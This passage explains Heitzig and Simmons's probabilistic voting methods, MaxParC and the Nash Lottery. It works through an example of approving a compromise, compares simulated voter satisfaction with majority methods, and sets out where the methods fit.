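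For example, suppose seven of ten voters rate a compromise at 40 and the other three rate it at 0. The seven approve it because only 30% of voters hold out, which is below 40%. If the seven had rated it at 25, the 30% holding out would have exceeded their limit, and nobody would have approved it. A voter can therefore support a compromise without risking her favorite for an option that few others support. The group then draws one ballot at random, and among the options that this voter approves, the one with the most approval overall wins. An option that everyone rates above 0 is certain to win.

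Heitzig and Simmons compared these methods with eight others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for her least preferred option to 100% for her favorite.

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | about 67% |
| Nash Lottery and MaxParC | about 61% |
| Drawing one ballot and choosing that voter's favorite | about 57% |

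The most likely option had an average winning probability of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash Lottery, so chance still mattered a great deal. Most simulated voters preferred the results of majority methods, unsurprisingly, because those methods favor majorities. Heitzig and Simmons recommend their methods mainly for groups that make many everyday decisions, where good and bad luck should roughly even out. A group that votes once on a large package of linked issues couldn't count on that, and its members would also have to rate every package.
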